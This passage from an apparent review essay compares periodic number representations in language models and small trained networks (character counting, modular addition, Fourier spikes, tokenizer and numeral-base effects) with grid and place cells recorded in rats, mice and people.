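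One such head responds almost identically with 5 and with 17 characters left, but the model has several, each with a different offset, and their combined output distinguishes the remaining distances. Later layers represent the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

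Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of the attention heads involved in counting attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to computer code. Inserting it into ordinary prose shifted those heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Only a few of the 180 two-character strings they tested had a large effect, and most of those were also associated with code.

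### Why the curve ripples

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the curve's ripples are the best way to fit many distinct counts into a few dimensions. For example, 150 counts could be arranged in a ring, each with a vector that resembles its neighbours' vectors and is perpendicular to all the others. This is easy in 150 dimensions. With fewer dimensions, some of the similarities have to change, and the aim is to change them as little as possible.

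Because similarity depends only on distance around the ring, the table of similarities has the same form as the table of months, and its eigenvectors are waves. The closest approximation in five dimensions keeps the constant wave and the two slowest pairs. If these have equal strength, the similarity between two vectors separated by an angle θ is

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This is 1 at zero degrees, falls through 0 at 72 degrees to −0.25 at about 104 degrees, and rises again to 0.2 on the opposite side of the ring. A few slow waves can't make a narrow peak without such rebounds, which are the ringing in the model's character counts.

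The argument derives the ripples from the assumptions that the peaks are narrow and the dimensions are few. It doesn't explain why the model uses six dimensions. It is also only approximate, because real counts lie on a line with two ends and their peaks widen as the count grows. The approximation is still good, since waves account for at most 10% less of the variation than the same number of principal components, which are the best possible choice.

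These waves have no fixed period, unlike the period-10 waves in number embeddings, because a longer ring would stretch them. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a linear transformation can slide a curve made of waves along itself, which the boundary heads need, while most curves with as many bends don't allow this. So a wave pattern that follows from smoothness alone can still be used in a calculation, and rotation can work without short, fixed periods.

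### How close are the character counts to place cells?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the features for character count with place cells in an animal running along a track, and the features for characters remaining with boundary cells, which fire at a particular distance from a wall. They call the parallels suggestive but "not perfect".

The features resemble place cells in that each responds to one stretch of the line, neighbouring stretches overlap, and together they cover the whole range. But a place cell is a physical cell that an experimenter can record, while the ten features come from a method that breaks the model's activity into parts. The method gave similar features with different numbers of parts, so the division isn't arbitrary, though the continuous curve describes the model's computation equally well.

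Claude computes the character count in a way that is less like navigation. Path integration updates a running estimate with each step, whereas Claude's attention heads look back over the text at every token. Each head estimates how many tokens have passed since the last line break, multiplies by a typical token length of about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer give a good estimate, and heads in the next layer refine it.

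The comparison also relies on published descriptions of place cells, not on recordings compared directly with the model's activity. It supports a similarity in tuning but not in mechanism, and because it concerns place cells, it is not evidence that language models have anything like a grid code. The features widen at higher counts, which is closer to the behavior of number-tuned neurons, whose responses also broaden as their preferred number grows.

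## Training experiments that vary data, architecture and numeral base

To learn why models develop periodic codes, researchers train new networks and change one condition at a time, such as the training text or the numeral base. Intervening on an already trained model can show that it uses a periodic code, but not why it learned one. The first of these training experiments used very small networks and modular addition, in which sums wrap around by definition.

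### Addition mod 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers mod 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon answered all of the training pairs correctly but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

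The trained network adds by rotation on five circles. Its waves complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles as the number runs from 0 to 112, so their periods lie between about 2.2 and 8.1. The network combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs, a and b, into those of a + b, and then gives each possible answer c a score close to a weighted sum of five terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

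All five waves peak when c is the right answer. One wave alone would barely separate the candidates, because 113 marks on a circle are only 3.2 degrees apart and the best wrong answer would score 0.998 of the right one. No wrong answer is near the peak of all five waves, so adding them together separates the right answer more clearly. Nanda and colleagues found that removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

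They also found that grokking is less sudden than it looks. The circles formed gradually while the network was still relying on memorised answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped later, once weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) had removed the memorised answers.

None of the five periods is 2, 5 or 10, and nothing in the task favours any particular period. Multiplying every number by the same non-zero constant mod 113 reorders the numbers but keeps all the sums correct, and it turns a wave of one frequency into a wave of another. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to the random initial weights. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, attribute the waves themselves to a form of translation symmetry in the training pairs.

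In the networks studied in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), every neuron ends training with a single frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that training doesn't guarantee this outcome when the network has only one neuron.

### One algorithm or two?

The Clock algorithm adds by rotation, which requires the network to multiply features of the two numbers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found networks that add mod 59 without this multiplication. They called the new method the Pizza because it works with points inside the circle.

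A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle. With a period of 10, the numbers 1 and 3 are at 36 and 108 degrees, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 72 degrees. The midpoint of 6 and 8 lies in the opposite direction, at 252 degrees. Both sums leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 10, and the midpoint of any other pair with this remainder lies on the same line through the centre. To find the remainder, the network only has to identify the line, which it can do with absolute values instead of products.

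The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoints for 2 + 7 and 1 + 6 are both at the centre, though the answers are 9 and 7. Several circles with different frequencies make up for this, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. In one Pizza network, Zhong and colleagues measured 33% accuracy with a single circle and 91% with three.

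*The Clock and the Pizza* found that the method a network learned depended on its architecture. As the attention layer was allowed to depart further from giving every token equal weight, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza method to the Clock method. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that passed a test for circles. The test was strict, requiring the four largest components to be almost pure waves, but some of the networks that failed it arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

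Two later papers argue that the Clock and the Pizza are really one solution. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, start from the observation that a neuron in the first layer after attention receives roughly one wave in a plus one wave in b:

cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ)

If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron of frequency f, those neurons together receive only the sum of two points on a circle, which is the input the Pizza uses. If the two phases are independent, the neurons receive both points separately. In either case, they do not receive the rotated point that the Clock requires. Across hundreds of trained networks, the phases were nearly equal in both the Pizza and the Clock architectures. Even the Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues showed the Pizza's pattern. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that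 the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe the common solution as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each group of neurons that share a frequency narrows the answer to numbers that lie near one another on that group's circle, and together the groups leave one candidate. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks matched this prediction.

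I think this settles which features to expect more than it settles how the networks compute.

 

The outputs of the two published networks still differ, because the Pizza network's score for the right answer depends strongly on the distance between the inputs, while the Clock network's score depends on it much less. The networks can be counted as using one algorithm or two, depending on how detailed the description is.

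### Universality beyond modular addition

Addition mod 113 is one example of a group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) used seven groups to test whether separate networks learn the same things. One of these groups consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, and the task is to work out the effect of one reordering followed by another. Every group has a fixed list of basic patterns, called its irreducible representations.

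All the networks Chughtai and colleagues examined used patterns from the mathematical group's list, but which patterns a network used, and how many, varied with the random seed, even when the data and architecture were identical. They call this weak universality, meaning that one can list in advance the features a network might learn but not predict which ones it will learn.

Later work challenged their claim that the network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up for reorderings of five and six objects and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. Instead, nearly all neurons responded to sets of related reorderings, called cosets, such as all those that put a particular object in a particular place.

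The neurons in these networks output zero when their input is negative. When Stander and colleagues made them output the input's absolute value instead, accuracy stayed at 100% and the remaining error almost vanished. The matrix account doesn't predict this result, but their account explains it, because a coset neuron only has to signal whether its input is zero.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the matrices rearrange a small set of learned vectors, a structure both earlier teams had missed. They turned their explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks trained on five objects, whereas the earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. More than half the networks therefore still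 lack an explanation this complete, even though the task has only 14,400 possible inputs. Inferring a language model's method from its features is probably at least as hard.

### Why a spike does not guarantee a readable residue

Language models learn mostly from text, which doesn't require them to do modular addition. Fu and colleagues investigated what makes such models learn periods of 2, 5 and 10, and whether a Fourier spike means that a linear probe can read the residue. On the second question, they proved that a spike is necessary but not sufficient. Let Φ be the total power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T, which are those of all the waves that repeat after T steps. If Φ is zero, no linear probe can read n mod T better than chance. But even if Φ is arbitrarily large, the best linear probe may do hardly better than chance.

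The first part holds because Φ measures how far apart the average embeddings of the residue classes are. If Φ is zero, the numbers ending in 7 have the same average embedding as those ending in 8. This only prevents probes that rely on averages from telling the classes apart. Suppose 0, 2 and 4 have the one-dimensional embeddings −1, −1 and 2, while 1, 3 and 5 have 1, 1 and −2. Both sets average zero, but a threshold at zero correctly classifies four of the six numbers as even or odd. Logistic regression, the probe that Fu and colleagues use, would not produce this threshold, because when the averages are equal its best fit gives the embedding zero weight.

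For the second part, they construct an embedding with a single dimension:

e(n) = Ar + Bm

In the code Ar + Bm, r is the residue of n and m is the number of complete periods below n. With a period of 10, for example, the number 47 has r = 7 and m = 4. Suppose the code covers the numbers from 0 to 999 and A = 5. If B = 0.03, numbers ending in 7 have values between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 start at 40, so a linear probe can easily separate them. If B = 31, the values for numbers ending in 7 range from 35 to 3,104 and are mixed with all the others. A linear probe for ten classes can divide a line into at most ten stretches, and every long stretch contains all ten endings in nearly equal shares, so accuracy falls to about 10%, which is chance.

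Changing B moves all the class averages by the same amount, so Φ stays the same. However, B can affect whether the power at a period forms a peak. With B = 50, the formula becomes 5n, an ordinary number line, which has the same power at a period of 10 but no peak there, because the neighbouring frequencies are equally strong. With B = 31, there is still a peak, with about 2.6 times the power of its neighbours.

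### Architecture

To see whether this happens in practice, Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They used the Llama 3 tokenizer, which has a single token for each number from 0 to 999. They report probe performance as Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance and 100 when the probe is always right:

κ = 100 × (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

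For a period of 10, a κ of 85 means that the probe is right about 87% of the time.

Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in the count of number frequencies and in every system trained on text, including older word embeddings and large published models such as DeepSeek-V3. Readable residues were less common. The table gives κ at a period of 10 for the study's own models, trained with two optimizers (procedures for adjusting a network's weights during training).

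| Model | Muon optimizer | AdamW optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM, 12 layers | not tested | about 0 |

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are linear recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time and update a running memory by a mostly linear rule. An LSTM works the same way but with a more complicated update rule. The LSTM had more power at a period of 10 than the transformer, but its representations of numbers varied so much within each residue class that the classes overlapped. Along the direction that best separated the classes, the ratio of variation between classes to variation within them was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer.

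Reducing the LSTM to four layers made no difference. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised κ from chance to 39 at a period of 10 and to 85 at a period of 2. The recurrent design therefore did not fully explain the original LSTM's failure. The modified LSTM still scored well below the transformer at a period of 10.

### What the training text has to contain

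Fu and colleagues next kept the transformer and the Muon optimizer fixed and removed particular kinds of information from the training text.

| Change to training | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
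| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged for a sequence from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | about 0 |

The random draws kept each number as common as before but removed every connection between a number and its context. The spikes remained, so how often each number occurs is enough to produce them. For example, if people write multiples of 10 more often than other numbers, an embedding that recorded only how common each number is would show a spike at period 10, but it could not distinguish 3 from 7 if they were equally common.

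A model needs information about what occurs together to form readable residues, as the theory of translation symmetry would suggest. Some of this information comes from the words around a number. κ was still 45 when the model could see only one number at a time, and it fell to 28.8 when the numbers were replaced with realistic sequences from other documents. The 28.8 may understate what a model can learn from number sequences, since the swap also surrounded each number with misleading words. Other numbers clearly help too, because κ rose steadily as the model could see more of them together.

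The readable code may help the models learn arithmetic. During further training on sums of six-digit and nine-digit numbers, the model trained on unchanged text improved faster than the one trained on random draws. But the model trained on random draws had also missed everything else it could have learned about numbers from text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the code.

### Addition without any text

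In the remaining experiments, Fu and colleagues trained transformers of the same size only on addition, from random weights, with two seeds for each optimizer. When the numbers had up to nine digits and could span several tokens, all the runs developed the same spikes and almost perfectly readable residues modulo 2, 5 and 10. When every number and sum fitted into one token, the outcome depended on the seed and the optimizer. With Muon, peaks appeared at unrelated frequencies. With AdamW, one run eventually generalised to new sums and the other never did. None of the single-token runs had readable residues.

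The explanation is how the answer is divided into tokens. To add 123,456 and 700,800 in blocks of three digits, the model has to produce 256 for the last block, because 456 + 800 is 1,256 and the thousand carries over. The next block is 123 + 700 + 1 = 824. Each block of the answer is therefore a sum mod 1,000, and 1,000 is a multiple of 2, 5 and 10. The models also used the same vectors for input and output numbers, so training them to produce the answer directly shaped the embeddings. In the single-token task, the sums never exceeded 999, so the examples would have been identical whether the task was addition mod 1,000 or mod 1,111.

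Another experiment changed only the tokenizer. On six-digit addition, a model that read numbers in three-digit blocks learned the usual periods, while one whose tokenizer put most numbers into a single token showed neither the spikes nor readable residues. The single-token approach needs a far larger vocabulary, so each number appears much less often in training, which may have contributed to the failure. The comparison between the nine-digit and three-digit runs doesn't have this problem because both used the same tokens.

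### Bases 15 and 16

Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in different numeral bases. In base 10, the probes read residues modulo 2, 5 and 10 perfectly, and in base 15 they did so for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes performed at chance.

They explain the difference with the Chinese remainder theorem. Addition mod 10 splits into independent problems mod 2 and mod 5, and addition mod 15 into problems mod 3 and mod 5, but addition mod 16 can't be split this way because 16 is a power of 2. This can't be the full explanation, because whether a sum is odd depends only on whether each of the two numbers added is odd, in base 16 as much as in base 10, so a period of 2 should be somewhat useful in both. McCracken and colleagues also found that small networks learned a few clear frequencies for moduli such as 64 and 256, which are also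 powers of 2, and concluded that the modulus has little effect on what a network learns.

Changing the base to 15 nevertheless replaced the periods 2 and 10 with 3 and 15, and in decimal addition the familiar periods appeared only when the tokenizer split the numbers. This is good evidence that the periods in language models reflect the numeral system people write in and how tokenizers divide it. Finding a period of 10 in many models is therefore weak evidence that 10 would suit a learner that had never seen decimal notation, such as a rat.

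Large models also learn some periods that this account doesn't predict. In the 300-million-parameter models, residues for 3, 7 and 9 were close to unreadable. In Llama 3 8B, κ was 99.8 for a period of 3 but at chance for 7. In DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, κ was 98.8 for 3, 84.4 for 7 and 92.0 for 9. In decimal notation, one can find a number's residues for 3 and 9 by adding up its digits, but there is no comparably simple rule for 7.

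## Recordings of grid cells in animals and people

The periods in a rat's code for place can't come from decimal notation, because rats have never seen it. Before 2005, neuroscientists knew that neurons in one part of the entorhinal cortex fire at several separate spots, but they had recorded them in enclosures too small to show any order. Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005) used larger enclosures in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*. They recorded 211 cells in 14 rats, including 45 cells in a circular enclosure two metres across. Each of those 45 cells fired at the corners of equilateral triangles that covered the whole floor.

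To measure how regular the pattern was, the researchers made a map of each cell's firing rate, slid a copy over the original and calculated the correlation at every offset. A triangular lattice gives a central peak with six others around it. The average distance to those six peaks ranged from 39 to 73 cm across cells, but the six distances for a single cell typically had a standard deviation of 3.2 cm. When the researchers enlarged the enclosure, the cells had more firing fields at the same density.

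The fields repeat across space, but some are stronger than others. These differences in strength partly persisted when the rat returned 15 minutes later (a correlation of 0.35).

Hafting and colleagues also tested how the lattice depends on the surroundings. When they turned a card on the wall by 90 degrees, the lattices of all 24 cells they recorded turned with it. In total darkness, 33 cells kept their spacing for half an hour, though most fields shifted or blurred a little. In an unfamiliar room, the lattice appeared almost at once. Landmarks therefore seem to set the lattice's phase and orientation, while the brain generates the spacing itself, probably through path integration.

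In mice, by contrast, Chen, Manson and colleagues (2016) found in *Absence of Visual Input Results in the Disruption of Grid Cell Firing* that darkness substantially disrupted the lattice, even when head-direction cells were still working well. The two results may be compatible. Path integration accumulates errors, and in *Stellate Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex Are Required for Spatial Learning*, the accuracy of mice running along a virtual track fell steeply with distance. If an animal's estimate of its position drifts, a map averaged over many minutes will blur, even if the cells' firing patterns stay aligned with one another.

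### Modules and their spacings

Stensola, Stensola and colleagues (2012) found in *The entorhinal grid map is discretized* that grid spacing increases in steps from the top of the entorhinal cortex to the bottom. They recorded 968 grid cells in 15 rats, with up to 186 in a single rat. Before then, experimenters had recorded at most about a dozen grid cells in any one animal, and the increase looked smooth in data pooled from many rats.

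Stensola and colleagues sorted each rat's cells into bins by spacing and measured how unevenly the cells were distributed among the bins. The cells were more clustered by spacing than in shuffled versions of the same data, and more clustered by spacing than by depth in the brain, so the steps in spacing don't simply reflect where the electrodes stopped. Cells that shared a spacing usually shared an orientation too. No rat had more than four or five detectable modules, and the researchers estimated that the full number is below ten.

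In one rat with 62 recorded cells, the grid spacings clustered at 38.8, 48.4, 65.0 and 98.4 cm, so the ratios between neighbouring modules were 1.25, 1.34 and 1.51. The well-known ratio of 1.42 is an average. Across all the rats, the average ratios for the first, second and third pairs of modules were nearly constant, at 1.40, 1.43 and 1.43, but individual pairs vary much more. *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* gives a range of 1.2 to 2.0 for individual pairs, and averages of 1.4 to 1.7 from different studies. A coding theory that predicts a particular ratio can therefore fit the data across a fairly wide range of values.

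Grid spacings differ from rat to rat, and Stensola and colleagues found no preferred values. Language models, by contrast, nearly all have Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. Two rats need not have any period in common, so grid cells don't show spectral convergence even within one species. Rats do share the shape of the lattice, the division into modules and a rough ratio between spacings.

### Why a hexagonal lattice gives a torus

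The lattice of a grid cell is made of identical rhombus-shaped tiles. Let **a** and **b** be two sides of a tile, each as long as the grid spacing and 60 degrees apart. Any position on the floor is then

x = u**a** + v**b**

The whole-number parts of u and v identify the tile, and the fractional parts give the position within it. A grid module's activity depends only on the fractional parts. As the rat walks in the direction of **a**, the fractional part of u rises from 0 towards 1, then starts again at 0. The fractional part of v does the same along **b**. Because the two fractional parts cycle independently, their possible combinations form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, explain this as gluing two opposite edges of the rhombus together to make a tube, then gluing the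 ends of the tube together to make a torus.

A square lattice would also give a torus. The hexagonal arrangement adds a third wave. *Hexagons all the way down* describes an idealised grid cell as the sum of three plane waves, whose crests run across the floor in three directions:

r(x) = cos(**k₁**·(x − p)) + cos(**k₂**·(x − p)) + cos(**k₃**·(x − p))

Here p is the cell's shift, and the three vectors **k** have equal lengths and point 60 degrees apart. The angle-addition formulas turn each term into a mixture of one cosine and one sine of position, with weights that depend only on p. A module's idealised activity therefore varies along only six directions, however many cells it has, and these directions form three Fourier features of position. Only two of the three phases are independent, because **k₂** = **k₁** + **k₃**, so the activity lies on a two-dimensional surface.

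In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) looked for that surface in recordings of 7,671 neurons from three rats. They identified six modules and analysed 65 to 149 grid cells in each. Six principal components accounted for a particularly large share of each module's activity, as the three-wave description would suggest.

At each moment, a module's activity is one point in this six-dimensional space. To find the shape of the cloud of points, Gardner and colleagues placed a ball around each point and gradually enlarged the balls until they all overlapped. Holes appear and disappear as the balls grow, and those that persist over a wide range of ball sizes probably belong to the underlying shape. A torus is one connected piece with two separate loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules had these features, which persisted over a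 wider range of ball sizes than any feature in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

The shuffles randomly shifted each cell's spikes in time. This is a better control than shuffling labels, as Storan and colleagues did with the months, because each cell's firing stays smooth and only its coordination with the other cells is lost. The torus also can't be a copy of the space the rat explored, because the floor doesn't have that shape.

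di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, add a qualification. Using real recordings and a simple model, they found that rhythmic activity in the brain plays a key role in making the torus appear. Moving spikes by about 100 milliseconds had little effect on it.

### A pattern that survives sleep

Gardner and colleagues then recorded the same cells on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel. The lattices of individual cells became irregular there, but the torus remained. Each cell also kept roughly the same position on the torus, shifting by an average of 31.5 degrees between the open floor and the track, compared with 135.8 degrees in shuffled data. The irregularity therefore seems to come from how the brain maps the room onto the torus.

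The torus was detectable in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. In one of the two modules where it was not detected during slow-wave sleep, it appeared when the analysis included only cells that fire in bursts. The other module had just 72 cells, which may have been too few. A sleeping rat receives no information about movement through a room, so current experience can't be producing the pattern. Earlier experience could still have shaped the connections that maintain it, and Gardner and colleagues leave open whether those connections are built in or learned.

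They interpret the result as evidence for a continuous attractor network, in which the connections between cells permit only certain combinations of activity. In such a network, a bump of activity is stable at any point on the torus until a movement signal moves it. Dorrell and Whittington describe wiring that would move the bump. Each ordinary grid cell excites partner cells that have the same lattice but respond only when the animal moves in a particular direction. The partner for east excites the grid cell whose lattice lies slightly further east. When the animal runs east, the eastward partners are the most active, so the bump moves east.

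Dorrell and Whittington report that Vollan and colleagues estimated the connections between the two types of cell from the timing of their spikes and found this shifted pattern. Spike timing is indirect evidence about wiring, but the data matched the specific offset that the model predicted. Attractor models also require the cells in one network to share a spacing and orientation, which is what Stensola and colleagues found. A rival theory, in which interference between brain rhythms produces the lattice, predicts that cells with wider spacing have proportionally slower rhythms, but Stensola and colleagues found no such relationship.

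Silencing the hippocampus destroys the lattice of places on the floor where a grid cell fires. But in the experiment summarised by preLights' *During hippocampal inactivation grid cells maintain their synchrony*, the cells kept firing in step with one another. A researcher who looked only at maps of where each cell fired would have concluded that the code was gone.

### Disrupting grid cells

If animals use grid cells for path integration, damaging the cells should impair it. Lesions of the medial entorhinal cortex do impair path integration, but they also remove many other kinds of cell. *Impaired speed encoding and grid cell periodicity in a mouse model* lists several other treatments that break up the lattice, such as silencing the medial septum, which carries speed signals, or part of the thalamus, which supports the sense of direction. If an animal got lost after either treatment, the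 cause might be the loss of speed or direction signals rather than the disrupted lattice.

The most specific experiment that Dorrell and Whittington cite is by Gil and colleagues, who removed one type of glutamate receptor from the entorhinal cortex and nearby areas in mice. This disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice were worse at path integration.

*Disruption of the grid cell network in a mouse model* studied a genetic mouse model of Alzheimer's disease in which grid cells are disrupted. The mice had to find a food pellet in complete darkness and then carry it straight back to their refuge. When adult mice with the disease model first touched the wall, they were at the refuge 29% of the time, compared with 57% for healthy adults. The groups had only nine and eight mice, and the researchers didn't test path integration in the same animals whose grid cells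 they recorded. The disease model may also impair navigation in ways that don't involve grid cells.

Recordings during navigation give correlational evidence. Clark and Nolan (2024), in *Task-anchored grid cell firing is selectively associated with successful path integration-dependent behaviour*, found that grid cells in mice performing a memory task were sometimes anchored to the task environment and at other times tracked distance travelled independently of it. Mice did better on trials that required path integration when the cells were anchored. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* reports that grid cells in navigating mice follow movement accurately but switch between reference frames. A fixed lattice attached to the room is therefore too simple a description of how grid cells fire during navigation.

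None of these experiments is as precise as the interventions on language models. Feucht and colleagues shifted a sum inside Llama and checked for the matching change in its answer. An equivalent animal experiment would shift the phase of a grid module by a known amount and check whether the animal misjudges its position by the matching distance. The existing experiments show only that path integration is worse without normal grid cells.

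### Walls, volumes and tracks

Stensola and colleagues found that many grid lattices were stretched in one direction, and that in some rats the modules stretched at right angles to each other, following the walls of the square box. In a test of 51 cells from four rats, they also moved one wall inwards, reducing a box of 150 by 150 cm to 150 by 100 cm. The modules with the smallest spacing barely changed, while those with larger spacing compressed to fit the new box. Modules can therefore respond to walls independently, although Waaga and colleagues found that they stay coordinated in darkness.

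The firing fields of grid cells may not form a regular lattice in three dimensions. Theorists had predicted that the fields would fill a volume like tightly stacked oranges, but Kim and Maguire (2019) found no recording that clearly showed this when they reviewed the evidence in *Can we study 3D grid codes non-invasively in the human brain?* In 2021, Ginosar and colleagues found that the fields of flying bats kept a typical distance from their neighbours without forming an overall lattice, and Grieves and colleagues found irregular fields in rats climbing through a three-dimensional maze.

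One-dimensional tracks are the most relevant case for number, which also has one dimension. On a straight track, the fields of a grid cell are often unevenly spaced. Yoon and colleagues showed in 2016 that this firing fits a straight slice through a two-dimensional lattice. The uneven spacing comes from the lattice's three plane waves. If the lattice has a spacing of 50 cm and the track runs at 10 degrees to one of its axes, the track crosses the three sets of crests at different angles, so the waves have periods of about 46, 57 and 249 cm along it. Their sum has peaks of different heights at uneven distances. The firing repeats every 50 cm only if the track runs exactly along an axis.

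*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports recordings from grid cells in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads held still. The mice could only run forwards or backwards along a virtual track, but the activity of their grid cells still lay on a two-dimensional torus. Changing the track's contrast, or how far it moved with each turn of the wheel, altered how the torus lined up with the track.

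If grid cells represented number, their spectrum might look quite different from a language model's, which has spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. A single grid module could have three periods that seem unrelated, with the highest frequency equal to the sum of the other two. A search for evenly spaced peaks could miss such a code.

### The sixfold signal in people

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, because they depend on patients with epilepsy who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations* (Bin Khalid, Reifenstein and colleagues, 2024) cites only two such studies of grid cells, from 2013 and 2017. Most of the human evidence comes from functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen across small blocks of tissue.

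Each block contains thousands of neurons. Their lattices have different phases, so their total activity should be about the same wherever the person is. What may vary is the response to the direction of movement. A hexagonal lattice has an axis every 60 degrees, and if activity is higher for movement along the axes, it should rise and fall six times as the direction φ goes through a full turn. Researchers use half of the data to fit

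signal = c + b₁ cos 6φ + b₂ sin 6φ

The two coefficients give the orientation of the presumed lattice, because the signal peaks where 6φ equals the angle of the point (b₁, b₂). If b₁ and b₂ are equal and positive, that angle is 45 degrees, so the peaks are at 7.5 degrees and every 60 degrees after that. The researchers then test whether the signal in the other half of the data is higher for movement near those directions than midway between them. They split the data because the formula always gives some orientation, even for noise, but an orientation fitted to noise shouldn't predict new data.

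This signal repeats with direction rather than position, and it contains no information about spacing. A person's heading is also circular regardless of how the brain processes it.

It isn't even clear how grid cells would produce the signal. Bin Khalid and colleagues simulated 1,024 of them and compared three explanations:

- Some grid cells also respond to direction, and their preferred directions line up with the lattice axes.
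- Movement along an axis activates fewer cells more often, so those cells tire.
- Neighbouring cells have similar phases, so their activity doesn't average out.

The first explanation worked best, but the signal weakened as the cells' preference for direction became broader, and the evidence that preferred directions line up with the lattice's axes needs confirmation. There were too few data on real cells to judge the second explanation, and the third had little support. The size of the signal also depended considerably on the simulated person's route. If the first explanation is right, the scanner detects a subset of direction-sensitive cells and reveals the lattice only indirectly.

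Many laboratories have found the sixfold signal, and some have replicated it in independent data. *Entorhinal grid-like codes for visual space during memory formation* (Graichen, Linder and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the direction of eye movements while people looked at pictures. The signal appeared in one study of 29 participants and in another of 20, though only on the left side of the brain in the second. Fourfold, fivefold, sevenfold and eightfold patterns were not significant in either study. Testing each pattern separately against zero gives weaker evidence than showing that the sixfold pattern is stronger than the others.

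The link to behaviour is less consistent. Graichen and colleagues expected people with a stronger signal to have better memory, but in the first study these people remembered fewer pictures (a correlation of −0.51 between signal strength and memory performance). Earlier studies had linked stronger signals to better navigation in some tasks and worse navigation in another.

Results from three-dimensional space are another reason for caution. Kim and Maguire moved people through a virtual zero-gravity environment and reported preliminary evidence that an fMRI signal in the left entorhinal cortex fitted one of the stacked-orange lattices. Later recordings from bats and rats showed no such lattice, so either people differ from those animals or a grid-like fMRI signal can arise without a regular grid.

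### Values, concepts and sounds

Researchers have also found the sixfold signal when people think about things other than places. In these experiments, two quantities define a flat space, and changes in them are movements across it. In *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making* (2024), Nitsch, Garvert and colleagues showed 46 people two options whose values changed step by step, and asked which would be worth more at the next step. If both options gain 10 points, the movement is at 45 degrees; if only the first gains points, it is at 0 degrees. The entorhinal signal varied with this angle in a sixfold pattern.

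In *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* (2023), Viganò, Bayramova and colleagues used invented molecules with two bonds of adjustable length. Forty people learned to recognise two target molecules and then imagined others changing shape. A grid-like signal appeared in several brain regions, including the entorhinal cortex, and its strength depended on how close the imagined molecule was to the target. Pezzulo and colleagues describe similar findings in people comparing fictional characters by competence and popularity, and in a macaque choosing between rewards of different sizes and probabilities.

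*Spatially periodic computation in the entorhinal-hippocampal circuit during navigation* reports a sixfold signal in the entorhinal cortex of 33 people who adjusted two features of an unfamiliar object. It also reports a threefold signal in the hippocampus, which the researchers had predicted but nobody had reported before. One control is weaker than it looks because the researchers tested other symmetries in the part of the entorhinal cortex they had selected for its significant sixfold signal, which favours the sixfold result. A separate analysis that didn't assume an orientation also found the sixfold pattern, so the finding doesn't depend on that control alone.

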